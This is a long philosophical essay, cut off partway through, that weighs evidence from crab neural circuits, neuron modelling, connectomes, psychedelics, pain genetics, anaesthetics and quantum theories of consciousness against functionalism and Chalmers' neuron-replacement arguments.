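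As a crab's ganglion warms up, the pyloric rhythm gets faster, but over a wide range of temperatures each group of neurons keeps its place in the cycle, as *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?* describes. This requires the delays between groups to shorten along with the cycle, because delays fixed in milliseconds would take up a growing share of it. *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness* gives the range for normal activity as 7 to 27 °C. Outside the range a crab can tolerate, its rhythm breaks down at temperatures and in ways that vary between crabs.

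Acid and alkali have similarly varied effects. The usual explanation, set out in *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit*, is that different mixtures of channels produce similar rhythms under ordinary conditions but differ in resilience. In that paper's models, a circuit can withstand a drug-like change at one temperature but fail under the same change at another. Onasch and Gjorgjieva (2020) likewise found in *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability* that model circuits with similar behaviour sometimes respond very differently when the strength of a channel changes.

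An animal's history can leave hidden differences of this kind. When researchers repeatedly bathed crab ganglia in a high-potassium solution, the PD neurons fired as usual in ordinary solution between baths, but their responses to later baths changed. *Repeated applications of high potassium elicit long-term changes in a motor circuit* suggests that the balance of channels had probably shifted with no visible effect until the next challenge. Sakurai and colleagues found similar hidden differences between the neural circuits of individual molluscs, which could explain why the same injury affects some of them more than others.

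A defender of the insensitivity premise can accept all of this. Functional organisation, as Chalmers defines it, includes how each component would behave in any state, so it covers what a circuit would do when hot as well as what it does when cool. Two crabs whose circuits fail at different temperatures therefore differ in organisation, even if their recordings at 11 °C were indistinguishable. They don't refute the premise, because it only concerns changes that keep the organisation fixed.

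However, if this defence takes "the same organisation" to mean the same response to every possible stress, the studies of healthy crabs no longer count as cases in which the organisation stayed fixed while the chemistry varied. They show only that the chemistry can vary while activity in one set of conditions stays the same. A defender who wants to use the studies needs a coarser notion of organisation, which includes the rhythm in everyday conditions but not the conditions under which it breaks down. Under that notion, two people with the same organisation could think alike when healthy but differently with a fever.

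Some biological detail may exist because it lets cells keep working under a wider range of conditions. Schneider and colleagues simulated many versions of a type of neuron from the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. Some models had all 15 of the cell's ion channel types and others had only five. Five were enough for the cell's ordinary output, but the other ten made it more reliable: among models with all 15, working combinations were more common and held up better when channel levels changed.

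### Inside a single neuron

The crab work examines how a neuron's channels affect its circuit, while a separate line of research examines how complicated a single neuron is. An old simplification has the neuron add up its inputs and fire when the total passes a threshold. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes an improvement by Poirazi and Mel (2003), who found that predicting the output of a pyramidal neuron, the main type of excitatory cell in the cortex, takes an artificial neural network with two layers. The units in one layer represent the cell's branches, each of which responds nonlinearly to its own inputs, and the other layer represents the cell body.

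Poirazi and Mel's account comes from work that aimed to match a neuron's average firing rate. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, aimed to match individual spikes to the millisecond. They ran a detailed simulation of a large pyramidal neuron, recorded its inputs and outputs, and trained artificial networks to predict the outputs from the inputs. The networks needed five to eight layers to match the neuron well. When they removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

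NMDA receptors stay blocked until the cell's voltage has risen, so an input has a much larger effect if it arrives while another is still raising the voltage. In *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons*, Oláh, Pedersen and Rowan (2022) show that with NMDA receptors, two closely spaced inputs could set off a spike in a simulated cell, which allowed the cell to detect coincidences in a narrow window of time.

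Depth is a rough measure of a neuron's complexity, because the number of layers needed depends on the kind of network and on how close the match must be. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* points out that the performance of Beniaguev's networks nearly levels off at four layers. Still, the seven-layer version uses a large number of adjustable parameters, 9.2 million, to model one cell.

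These results count against the view that a simple adding device could replace each neuron and produce the same spikes, but not against a functionalism that describes neurons more finely. The trained network predicts the simulated neuron's spikes well without containing any receptors, because it has learned what they do. Oláh's team also got an artificial network to reproduce the effect of NMDA receptors, including coincidence detection. The NMDA receptor is therefore an example of a detail that matters to function but that something non-biological can stand in for.

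In both studies, however, the artificial network learned from a simulated neuron, so it could reproduce only the biology that the simulation included. Neither study shows that the same method would capture a living cell's behavior over days, as its synapses change and modulators alter its channels.

### Signals outside the wiring diagram

Neurons also communicate without synapses by releasing neuropeptides, short chains of amino acids that can diffuse through the tissue and act on any cell with the right receptor. In the crab, one neuropeptide switches on a current in the LP neuron and strongly affects the frequency and timing of the pyloric rhythm. According to *The Consistency of Gastropod Identified Neurons Distinguishes Intra-Individual Plasticity From Inter-Individual Variability*, a general lesson of research on invertebrates is that one anatomically fixed circuit can produce several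 motor patterns, depending on which amines and peptides reach it. A complete map of the synapses therefore wouldn't be enough to predict which pattern the circuit will produce.

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a nearly complete map of their synapses since 1986, so they can test how well a wiring diagram predicts activity on the scale of a whole nervous system. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons one at a time and recorded which others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head. The responses differed from what the wiring diagram predicted, and experiments with mutant worms showed that this was partly because neurons also signal outside synapses. Some of these signals acted in under a second between neurons with no direct connection. The atlas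 also predicted the worm's spontaneous brain activity better than models based on anatomy did.

*The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez et al., 2023) presents a draft map of which neurons could signal to which others through peptides. It combines data on which cells make each peptide, which cells have its receptor, and how the two bind. The network is dense, and several of its hubs are neurons that researchers had hardly studied. The map shows possible routes, and experiments like Randi's are needed to show which ones the worm uses.

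The evidence from the worm is mixed for the insensitivity premise. A description of its nervous system that includes only synapses is too coarse, because it leaves out signals that affect which neurons are active. Adding those signals, with their senders, receivers, speeds and strengths, would fix this. Neither study suggests that it would matter if a different molecule carried the same signals to the same cells. But substitution would be difficult in practice, because a peptide's reach depends on how it diffuses, how quickly enzymes destroy it and which cells make its receptor, and a substitute would have to match all of these.

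### What whole-brain models leave out

If the chemistry mattered to everything a brain does, a model without it would predict very little. The most informative test so far is the fruit fly brain model in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu et al., 2024). It contains more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million synaptic connections, taken from a wiring map of a real fly. All the model neurons follow the same simple rules. Inputs raise or lower a neuron's voltage, the voltage leaks back towards its resting level, and the neuron fires if the voltage crosses a threshold. Each neuron's predicted transmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits its targets. The model leaves out neuropeptides and differences in ion channels between neurons.

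When Shiu's team activated the sugar-sensing neurons in the model, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to sugar and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. It also predicted which neurons in the feeding region would drive motor neurons, and the team confirmed this by using light to activate those cells in live flies. Similar simulations identified the circuit a fly uses to groom its antennae. So the wiring, together with whether each connection is excitatory or inhibitory, is enough to answer some questions about fly behaviour.

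These are mainly questions about which neurons take part, and the wiring strongly constrains the answers. Sugar-sensing neurons can only drive the cells they reach, whatever the exact mix of channels. How a neuron fires depends more on its channels. In *Modeling the Influence of Ion Channels on Neuron Dynamics in Drosophila*, changing channel levels by up to fourfold, roughly the range measured in real neurons, produced different firing patterns. A model in which all neurons share the same channels can't reproduce that variety. It also can't predict what changes when a fly is hungry or asleep if those changes depend on modulators the model lacks.

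Models of larger brains are usually much coarser. Davison and Appukuttan (2022), in *A faster way to model neuronal circuitry*, describe models in which each equation covers the combined activity of hundreds of thousands or millions of neurons. These models can run on an ordinary desktop computer and have helped researchers understand how activity is coordinated across the whole brain. Studying how individual neurons and synapses interact requires a far more detailed model and far more computing power. How much detail a brain model needs therefore depends on what it is for.

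Emulation is more ambitious than this kind of prediction, since an emulation would have to do whatever the brain does. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* divides the problem into mapping a brain's structure, recording its activity and building the model. Research on the worm shows why the recordings are necessary. Its synaptic map has existed for decades, but the map alone still predicts the animal's neural activity less well than direct measurement of the signals does.

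### Scale separation

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap for the field, identified scale separation as the assumption on which emulation projects depend. Scale separation holds if one can model the brain's behaviour at some level without reference to anything below it. A modeller could then, for example, track spikes and synapses and ignore individual proteins. Most participants at the workshop behind the roadmap guessed that an emulation would need a level somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the chemistry of metabolism. That range contains most of the details in dispute here.

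A LessWrong essay, *Is the mind a program?*, argues that no level of detail is suitable for reproducing a person's experience on a practical computer. According to the essay, a suitable level would have to be simple enough to simulate, include everything that determines the experience, and be causally closed, which means that its present state predicts its future state without help from lower levels. Spikes alone are simple enough but not closed, because other things affect when neurons fire. Adding those things improves closure but makes the simulation more complex.

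The essay's main example, taken from the philosopher Rosa Cao (2022), is ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. ATP also affects neural activity, and a model that omitted ATP or represented it by an average would leave out these effects. ATP spreads waves of activity through astrocytes, a type of non-neuronal brain cell, and these waves can affect nearby neurons. Outside cells, ATP breaks down into adenosine, which inhibits spiking and seems to be a major cause of sleepiness. Inside neurons, ATP is a source of a signalling molecule that can alter the response to the next input in less than a second, partly by changing how much transmitter the cell releases. A model that includes these effects must then account for whatever governs the movement of ATP, and so on to finer levels of detail.

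The author also argues that evolution had no reason to separate the levels cleanly. Computers need that separation because people want to run the same program on different machines, whereas a brain runs only one mind. Separation also wastes energy: chips that tie software closely to hardware can be 10,000 times more efficient than ordinary processors. Natural selection builds new mechanisms out of what already exists, so we should expect the levels to be tangled.

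Readers of the essay replied that perfect closure is an impossible standard. Even a laptop fails to meet it, since a loose wire can change what the computer does, yet wires appear in no description of the software. They also said the author needs to show that a mechanism like ATP signalling has a major computational role, because leaving it out of a model might only remove a source of error. The author accepts that closure comes in degrees and that each mechanism is doubtful on its own, but replies that with so many candidates, some probably matter.

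That answer doesn't fully support the essay's conclusion. Suppose there are 50 such mechanisms, each with an independent 5% chance of mattering. The chance that at least one matters is about 92%, but the expected number is only two or three, and a modeller could add that many. The essay's conclusion requires that each added mechanism make many more necessary, and that their effects never average out. Whether this happens is an empirical question, and the crab results suggest that the effects sometimes do average out. Warming the ganglion by 10 °C disturbs every protein in it, yet within the normal temperature range the order and relative timing of the bursts stay the same. A modeller who wanted to predict only that order and timing could ignore a great deal of molecular detail.

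The crab evidence also suggests an evolutionary reason for some separation, which the essay overlooks. Brains don't need to run other brains' software, but they need to work despite variation in their own parts. Prinz and her colleagues point out that behaving appropriately presumably matters far more to an animal than the exact strength of any one synapse, and they suggest that the animal may regulate the performance of the network as a whole. Selection for reliable behaviour would favour circuits whose output doesn't depend on the exact value of each component. Such circuits don't require the neat layers of a computer, and selection would protect only the outputs that affect survival or reproduction.

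The protection also varies with the function and the kind of stress, even within one animal. In living crabs, *In vivo effects of temperature on the heart and pyloric rhythms* found that the heartbeat was more stable at high temperatures than the pyloric rhythm. In isolated ganglia, the heart's neurons tolerate acid better, while the stomach's tolerate alkali better. The evidence therefore supports insensitivity to chemistry for particular functions, within a limited range of variation and under particular conditions, rather than for the nervous system as a whole. The crab experiments are convincing partly because they specify the function, range and conditions. Nobody has measured the corresponding limits for human thought, but many ion channel mutations cause epilepsy, which shows that limits exist.

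## What drugs, anaesthetics and gene variants show about experience

Wine changes how people experience a party, and a few breaths of anaesthetic make a patient unconscious. Anyone who thinks that neurotransmitters, receptors and ion channels make no difference to experience has to explain such drug effects, including some that involve a single type of receptor or channel.

### One receptor

LSD activates several kinds of serotonin and dopamine receptor. To find out which ones matter to its effects, researchers combined it with ketanserin, a drug that blocks the serotonin 2A receptor. *Changes in global and thalamic brain connectivity in LSD-induced altered states* describes a double-blind trial in which 24 healthy volunteers took a placebo, 100 micrograms of LSD, and the same dose of LSD with ketanserin on three separate occasions. LSD alone had its usual subjective effects and changed how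 closely activity in different brain regions rose and fell together. Ketanserin fully blocked both effects.

Ketanserin also works once a trip has begun. In *Ketanserin Reverses the Acute Response to LSD*, Becker, Klaiber and colleagues (2022) gave volunteers 40 milligrams of ketanserin an hour after 100 micrograms of LSD, and the effects of the LSD lasted about 3.5 hours instead of 8.5. According to *Trip killers*, a review of drugs for ending a psychedelic experience early, ketanserin did not change how the body absorbed or cleared the LSD. The volunteers still had LSD in their blood, but ketanserin kept it from acting on the receptor.

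The same receptor matters for mescaline and psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms. In *Acute dose-dependent effects of mescaline*, a trial with 16 volunteers, ketanserin strongly reduced all of mescaline's acute effects, though perhaps not completely. When the researchers later asked what they had taken, four volunteers thought the combination was a low dose of mescaline alone. *Depression, Mindfulness, and Psilocybin* summarises an experiment in which Carter and colleagues gave ten people 50 milligrams of ketanserin before 215 micrograms of psilocybin per kilogram of body weight. Ketanserin reduced their hallucinatory symptoms but did not block psilocybin's effect on binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different picture and the person's experience switches between them every few seconds. Psilocybin slowed the switching with or without ketanserin, so it seems to affect vision by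 at least one other route.

### One sodium channel

People born without a working copy of the gene SCN9A can break a bone, burn a hand or have a tooth pulled without feeling pain. The gene carries the instructions for Nav1.7, a sodium channel found mostly in the nerve cells that detect injury. *Functional confirmation that the R1488\* variant in SCN9A results in complete loss-of-function* counts more than 30 variants that cause the condition. Babies with the condition bite their own tongues and lips without distress. Many people with it cannot smell, but they usually feel light touch, vibration and the position of their limbs normally. Other variants make the channel overactive and cause attacks of extreme pain.

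The chemical change can be tiny. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* (2010) traces the condition in one Bedouin family to a single changed amino acid in the channel. When the researchers put the altered gene into cultured cells, the channel did not work at all.

### Chemistry and firing

Functionalists can explain all of these findings as they explain the dentist's injection, because each change also affects which cells fire. Nav1.7 amplifies small rises in voltage that might otherwise fall short of the threshold for a spike. Without it, the nerve cells that detect injury do not fire properly, so the brain never gets the signal.

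A mutation in a different sodium channel, Nav1.9, supports this reply. *Pathophysiology of Nociception and Rare Genetic Disorders with Increased Pain Threshold* describes two unrelated patients who could not feel pain because this channel was overactive. The overactivity kept the voltage of their pain-sensing cells so high for so long that the cells could not produce spikes. Losing Nav1.7 and having too much Nav1.9 activity are opposite chemical changes, but both stop the cells from firing normally and abolish pain, as we should expect if the channels affect pain through firing.

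*Congenital Pain-Insensitivity Syndromes in Perioperative Anesthesia and Analgesic Target Identification* reports that in mice, losing Nav1.7 also reduces how much transmitter pain-sensing cells release in the central nervous system, and that this reduction involves the body's own opioids. The reduction is also a functional change, since it alters the signal that the next cell receives.

Psychedelics affect firing too. According to *Psilocybin for the treatment of Alzheimer's disease*, activating the serotonin 2A receptor excites pyramidal neurons, while activating the 1A receptor inhibits them. So when ketanserin blocks the 2A receptor, it prevents both a chemical change and a change in firing, and the experiment can't show which one the trip depends on.

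To separate the two, researchers would need to change one and hold the other fixed. There are four combinations:

| | Ordinary firing | LSD-like firing |
|---|---|---|
| No LSD at the receptors | A sober volunteer | Someone whose neurons an engineer drives in the pattern of a trip |
| LSD at the receptors | Someone on LSD whose neurons an engineer holds to their ordinary pattern | A volunteer on LSD |

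The ketanserin trials compare only the sober volunteer with the volunteer on LSD. Functionalists expect everyone in the right-hand column to have a trip and nobody in the left-hand column to. If LSD at the receptors makes its own contribution to experience, at least one of the engineer's subjects should have an experience that functionalists don't predict. Nobody can run the engineer's experiment, because it would require controlling billions of neurons individually, to the millisecond.

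Researchers have done something similar for anaesthesia, though far more crudely. *Comprehensive profiling of anaesthetised brain dynamics across phylogeny* reports that electrically stimulating the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, reversed the characteristic dynamics of anaesthesia in macaques. Stimulation can therefore undo at least some of an anaesthetic's effects on brain activity without removing the drug. But it also makes neurons release transmitters, so even in this experiment the chemistry changed along with the firing.

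### Different drugs, similar unconsciousness

Anaesthetics also provide some of the best evidence that different chemistry can have the same result. Propofol acts on GABA receptors and inhibits the neurons that have them. Ketamine blocks NMDA receptors, and dexmedetomidine blocks the release of norepinephrine, one of the brain's modulators. Any of the three can leave a patient unresponsive.

*Similar destabilization of neural dynamics under different general anesthetics* examines whether these drugs cause unconsciousness by disturbing the brain in the same way. Adam Eisen and colleagues at MIT recorded cortical activity in animals during infusions of each drug and estimated how stable it was. In a stable system, activity soon returns to its baseline after a disturbance. Suppose a tone pushes the activity away from its baseline, and a fraction *a* of the deviation survives each time step,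 so that *aⁿ* of it remains after *n* steps. If *a* is 0.5, less than 1% remains after 7 steps. If *a* is 0.9, that takes 44 steps, and if *a* reaches 1, the activity never returns. The team used a much more elaborate method to measure the same kind of property.

All three drugs made the cortex less stable, and it took longer to recover from sounds. Its instability closely followed moment-to-moment changes in how conscious the animals seemed. Earl Miller, one of the senior researchers, told Trafton (*Three anesthesia drugs all have the same effect in the brain*) that the measure alone does not show which drug an animal has received.

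MIT's *Different anesthetics, same result* describes a second similarity, which Miller found with Bardon and other colleagues. Under both ketamine and dexmedetomidine, brain waves fell out of step within each hemisphere and into step across the two.

However, two brain states can give the same reading on one measure and still differ greatly, just as flu and malaria can produce the same temperature. Anaesthetics do differ on other measures. The next table adds xenon, which blocks NMDA receptors as ketamine does. It draws on *Emergent multiscale organisation of neural dynamics fragments in anaesthesia* and *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum*. The brain waves in the table are those that scalp electrodes pick up.

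| Drug | Main target | Typical brain waves | Typical experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol | GABA receptors | More slow waves, and more alpha waves (about 10 per second) at the front of the head | None that patients can report |
| Dexmedetomidine | Norepinephrine release | Slow waves and spindles, much like ordinary deep sleep | At light doses, patients are easy to rouse and may stay aware of their surroundings |
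| Ketamine | NMDA receptors | Fast activity, with bursts of gamma waves (above 30 per second) | Often a dream-like state, cut off from the surroundings |
| Xenon | NMDA receptors | More slow waves | None that patients can report |

Individual neurons also respond differently to these drugs. *Dexmedetomidine Preserves Activity of Neurons in Primary Somatosensory Cortex* found that, at similar depths of sedation, propofol and ketamine suppressed neurons in the part of the cortex that handles touch, while dexmedetomidine left them active. *Esketamine Preserves Network Connectivity and Promotes Recovery in Consciousness Disorders* found more complex and better-connected brain activity in patients with disorders of consciousness under esketamine, a form of ketamine, than under propofol.

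Even the shared effect of anaesthetics depends partly on how researchers measure it. The thalamus researchers compared brain activity across humans, three other mammals and a roundworm, using more than 6,000 statistical features, and found a common profile of anaesthesia. That profile included activity fluctuating on shorter timescales, whereas Eisen's team found slower recovery from sounds. The results are compatible, because recovering from a sound is different from fluctuating spontaneously, but they make it harder to identify one disturbance that all anaesthetics share.

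The differences between ketamine and xenon are a problem for both sides. Both drugs block the NMDA receptor, but only ketamine often produces dreams, so blocking the receptor can't by itself explain them. Ketamine's dreams also challenge the view that the loss of stability fully accounts for what anaesthetics do to consciousness. If that view were right, then once we knew how unstable a patient's cortex was, learning which drug she had taken would tell us nothing more about her experience. But if ketamine and propofol destabilise human brains equally, learning that she had taken ketamine would tell us that she was much more likely to be dreaming. Nobody has tested this directly, because the stability recordings come from animals and the dream reports from people. A functionalist can reply that stability is too coarse a measure of the brain's organisation, and the differences in brain waves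 and in individual neurons suggest that it is.

Anaesthetics are good evidence that unconsciousness has many possible chemical causes, but they would not show that consciousness itself is insensitive to chemistry, even if every drug disturbed the brain identically. Many chemical changes could abolish consciousness even if it needed a very particular chemistry, just as an empty tank, a flat battery or a jammed wheel can stop a car that needs petrol to run. To show that consciousness is insensitive to chemistry, we would need brains that stay conscious in the same way while their chemistry varies.

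### Xenon with and without spin

Some researchers believe that experience depends on physical details even finer than receptors. The most striking evidence comes from xenon, a gas that hardly reacts with anything but still works as an anaesthetic. Its isotopes have different numbers of neutrons but virtually identical chemistry. Xenon-129 and xenon-131 have nuclear spin, a quantum property that makes the nucleus slightly magnetic, while xenon-132 and xenon-134 do not.

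Li and colleagues, in *Nuclear Spin Attenuates the Anesthetic Potency of Xenon Isotopes in Mice* (2018), divided 80 male mice into four groups and gave each group a different xenon isotope. They measured the concentration at which half the mice no longer turned over when placed on their backs. Xenon is a weak anaesthetic, so all the mice also breathed 0.5% isoflurane, a much stronger one. The concentrations were 15% and 16% for the isotopes without nuclear spin, and 22% and 23% for those with it. The team suggested that xenon with spin might take part in conscious processing and so partly counteract its own anaesthetic effect.

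They also calculated how much of each isotope would be needed without isoflurane, and got 70% and 72% for the isotopes without spin, and 99% and 105% for those with it. On these figures, spin reduces xenon's potency by about 30%. But no mouse could survive in 99% xenon, which leaves almost no oxygen, and 105% is impossible at normal pressure. The figures fit the usual assumption that the effects of two anaesthetics add up. If they do, xenon supplied only about a fifth of the anaesthesia in every group, and isoflurane supplied the rest.

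The result is therefore very sensitive to the isoflurane concentration. If spin made no difference, but the mice that breathed isotopes with spin had received about 0.44% isoflurane instead of 0.50%, they would still have needed about 22% xenon. This explanation is not especially likely, because the error would have had to affect both groups with spin and neither of the others, but a repeat of the experiment would have to rule it out. The study also, oddly, gives the same margins of error, from 4 to 7 percentage points, for the measured and calculated concentrations, although the calculation multiplies each concentration by more than four and would normally multiply its margin too.

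No one seems to have independently replicated the result. *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience*, which is sympathetic to the idea, discusses what the difference would mean "if confirmed". Wang and Ozturk (2026) caution in *Xenon Anesthesia and Nuclear Spin Effects in Chiral Systems* that every interpretation, including their own, depends on whether the result is reproducible.

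Wang and Ozturk's own interpretation doesn't require xenon to take part in consciousness. Many biological molecules are chiral, meaning they could exist in left-handed or right-handed forms, though living things generally use only one. Such molecules let electrons of one spin through more easily than those of the other. Wang and Ozturk propose that they also affect how xenon nuclei with spin move through membranes and proteins, so that less of the gas collects where it acts. In their model, this raises the required concentration by about 50%, close to what Li's team measured.

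The modellers chose the strength of the effect from a plausible range and adjusted another constant to fit the mouse data, so the match is weak evidence. Under different assumptions about how quickly nuclei lose their spin orientation, the model predicts that xenon with spin is the stronger anaesthetic. Still, the model shows that a real difference between the isotopes could come from how much xenon reaches its target, in which case spin would affect consciousness only by reducing the effective dose.

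### Microtubules and falling asleep

Penrose and Hameroff's theory places consciousness in quantum states of protein filaments called microtubules. It predicts that anaesthetics work at least partly by disturbing microtubules, so a drug that stabilises them should make animals harder to anaesthetise. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this on eight male rats in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*. They put each rat in a chamber with 4% isoflurane and timed how long the rat took to lose the ability to right itself. They repeated this in several sessions before and after injecting the rat with epothilone B, a cancer drug that stabilises microtubules.

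After the drug, the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer (95% confidence interval 37 to 109 seconds), and seven of the eight slowed down. The difference was very large, at 1.9 standard deviations. The researchers who timed the rats did not know which had received the drug. When the team left out eight extreme measurements, the confidence interval fell to between 13 and 43 seconds.

The main weakness is that every rat had its drug-free sessions first, so a growing tolerance to isoflurane could explain some of the delay. By the team's most cautious estimate, tolerance accounts for 40 of the 69 seconds. Four other rats that never received epothilone B also took 69 seconds longer by the end of their first series of sessions, but that series lasted about 70 days, while the team followed the treated rats for at most 22 days after the drug. The daily trend is more worrying. After the injection,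 the treated rats took about 4.5 seconds longer each day, and so did the untreated rats when their sessions resumed after a break. Both figures are rough, but they suggest that repeated anaesthesia could account for more of the result than the team allows. A group given dummy injections on the same schedule would have shown how much.

Later work offers some support. *Quantum theories of consciousness*, a critical review, says another team broadly replicated and extended the effect with different microtubule drugs. In *Conscious active inference II*, Michael Wiest, the senior researcher on the rat study, calls a recent experiment in mice a dramatic confirmation. The evidence from people is more limited. Khan's team cites a study of cancer patients who had taken microtubule-stabilising drugs. During surgery, these patients needed more opioid painkillers than others, and their blood pressure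 rose more at the first incision, but they did not need significantly more anaesthetic.

Even if microtubule drugs delay anaesthesia, that isn't evidence that consciousness resides in microtubules. Neurons use these filaments to transport materials, including what their synapses need. An anaesthetic that interfered with this transport could weaken synapses and reduce firing, and a stabilising drug could protect against it. Khan and colleagues accept that their results are potentially consistent with such explanations, but reply that the quantum theory predicted an effect on microtubules, while conventional theories of consciousness make no prediction about them. This prediction counts somewhat in the quantum theory's favour, but a delay isn't evidence against conventional theories, because they never predicted that the drug would have no effect.

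### From behaviour to experience

The xenon and epothilone experiments measured whether a rodent turned over, which is only indirect evidence of whether it was conscious. An animal might fail to turn over because it is unconscious, or because it is awake but can't coordinate its legs. The same problem arises with people, since patients on ketamine who do not respond to anything may be having vivid dreams.

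Doctors know about these dreams because patients describe them afterwards. But a patient who has an experience under propofol and forgets it before waking gives the same report as one who experienced nothing. So the claim that propofol prevents patients from having experiences, rather than from remembering them, depends on assumptions about how experience, memory and report are related.

The psychedelic studies make a similar assumption. When volunteers take LSD with ketanserin and report nothing unusual, researchers conclude that they had no trip. They don't consider the possibility that LSD still had its full effect on experience and ketanserin only prevented the volunteers from noticing or mentioning it. To rule this out, researchers need the bridge premise, at least for healthy people whose thoughts, reports and behaviour are the same as on placebo.

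Critics of the bridge premise can rely on the reports in these studies without contradicting themselves. They can say that human reports are good evidence about human experience because the brain mechanisms behind reports and experience normally work together, and that this gives no reason to trust the reports of a brain with synthetic receptors. But then they need to explain which biological changes would make reports unreliable, and why the changes caused by LSD and ketanserin aren't among them.

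The same difficulty would affect the impossible experiment in which an engineer keeps someone's neurons firing in their ordinary pattern while LSD is bound to her receptors. She would say that she feels perfectly normal whichever side is right, because every neuron would fire as it would have without the drug. This leaves open whether any other evidence could decide between the two sides.

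## From function to consciousness: replacing neurons and trusting introspection

If LSD bound to someone's receptors but her neurons kept firing normally, nothing she said could reveal whether the drug had changed her experience. Philosophers who accept the bridge premise therefore argue for it indirectly. They argue that a person whose experience changed while her thoughts, reports and judgements stayed the same would be too strange to believe in. In the best-known version of the argument, they imagine replacing a brain's neurons one at a time.

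Cuda (1985) directed an early version of the neuron-replacement argument at Searle and other physicalists who rejected functionalism because it implies that a brain simulator built of water pipes would be conscious. He imagined many homunculi, tiny people who know a great deal of neurophysiology and carry devices that can read and change a neuron's state. They take over the jobs of the neurons of a man called Fred, one at a time. Anyone who thinks Fred would feel nothing once all his neurons had been replaced has to explain what happened to his experience along the way. Cuda didn't claim that this would establish functionalism, and he set aside dualists' objections. A decade later, Chalmers used silicon chips instead of homunculi and drew a conclusion that dualists can accept too.

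### What organizational invariance claims

That conclusion, known as the principle of organizational invariance, is that under our laws of nature, any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious system has qualitatively identical experiences. The two must also be in corresponding states at the time, because otherwise a sleeping twin might count as your duplicate without sharing your experiences.

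Chalmers calls his position nonreductive functionalism, because he holds that organisation determines experience without claiming that experience is nothing more than organisation.

The principle is a conditional claim about what a duplicate would experience if there were one. It leaves open whether anything except living tissue could be a duplicate. If silicon can't do what neurons do, the principle may still be true, but it doesn't apply to silicon.

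### One neuron at a time

Chalmers argues for the principle by supposing that it is false and that a silicon duplicate of a conscious man could feel nothing. The man, whom Mogensen calls Dave, is at a basketball game. He has a throbbing headache, the crowd is roaring, and the players wear bright red and yellow. The duplicate, Robot, is in the same situation and behaves the same way.

A surgeon could gradually turn Dave into a copy of Robot. She starts by replacing one neuron with a chip that does the same local job. Transducers convert the incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital form, the chip works out the response, and effectors convert it back. When she replaces a neighbouring neuron, the two chips can exchange digital signals directly, without any chemistry between them. As the silicon region grows, it uses chemistry only at its edges, and by the end it uses none. If glial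 cells, the brain's non-neuronal cells, contribute to the organisation, she replaces those too. The organisation stays the same at every step, so Dave keeps cheering and complaining about his head.

If Dave has vivid experiences at the start and none at the end, then they either vanish at one step or fade over many. If they vanish at one step, replacing a single neuron would take him from vividly experiencing a basketball game to experiencing nothing. The surgeon could then turn his experience on and off by swapping that neuron and its chip. She could even replace the neuron in pieces, until the change depended on only a few molecules. Chalmers says that no known fundamental law contains a jump like this, and that wherever the jump occurred, its location would be arbitrary.

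Sebastián and Martínez, whose proposal Mogensen discusses, tried to show that experience can be lost suddenly without a jump in the laws. In their model, the vividness of experience, *H*, changes at the rate *LH* + *H*³ − *H*⁵, where *L* tracks the number of active neurons. Vividness can settle only where this rate is zero, which happens at *H* = 0 and at any real solutions of *H*² = (1 ± √(1 + 4*L*))/2. When *L* is 0, vividness can settle at 1. As *L* falls to −0.25, this value falls to about 0.71. If *L* falls any further, the number under the square root is negative, so vividness can settle only at 0 and experience disappears. Although the equation is smooth, a patient's vividness can never settle between 0 and 0.71.

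Mogensen objects that nobody has given a reason to think vividness obeys an equation like this one, and that *H* still passes through every value on its way to 0. I think the model does weaken the claim that a sudden loss would need a unique kind of law. But the patient's experience still fades in the model, if only for a moment, and the model doesn't explain why he doesn't notice.

Fading seems more natural at first. Joe, a patient somewhere in the middle of the series, still has experiences, but they are much weaker than Dave's. He sees pale pink where Dave sees bright red, hears only a distant rumble, and feels only a twinge in his head. But he has the same functional organisation as Dave, so he exclaims at the bright uniforms and complains about the noise. If judgements are functional states, he also judges that the red is bright and that his head is throbbing. He is therefore wrong about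 almost everything he is experiencing, even though he is conscious, attentive and rational.

Chalmers finds Joe very implausible. In every familiar case, he says, conscious beings can generally judge their own experience accurately unless they are distracted or irrational. When people fall asleep, their experience also fades, but their functioning changes with it, and a drowsy person doesn't normally believe she is wide awake.

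Searle describes the patient differently. As silicon replaces more of his neurons, the patient realises that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but he hears his own voice telling the doctors that he sees a red object. He is right about his experience but can't act on what he knows. Chalmers replies that nothing in this patient's brain could account for the horror Searle describes. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did when he was enjoying the game, and Searle is unlikely to say that the new belief is in the chips.

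If experience neither vanishes nor fades, Robot is conscious. The same argument applies if we replace the neurons with homunculi, and then replace the many homunculi with one who does all their work and keeps written records, as in a version of Searle's Chinese room.

Chalmers denies that the argument is a sorites, though it resembles one. A sorites removes one grain at a time from a heap of sand and concludes that a single grain is still a heap. It ignores borderline cases, whereas Chalmers allows for cases between full experience and none, and argues for a separate reason that it is implausible that anyone would be in them.

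### Dancing qualia

Even if it works, the fading argument shows only that a duplicate has vivid experiences of some kind. A silicon duplicate might see blue where Dave sees red. The patients between them could then see intermediate colours and correctly judge them vivid and distinct, so none of them would be as badly mistaken as Joe. Chalmers addresses this possibility with another thought experiment.

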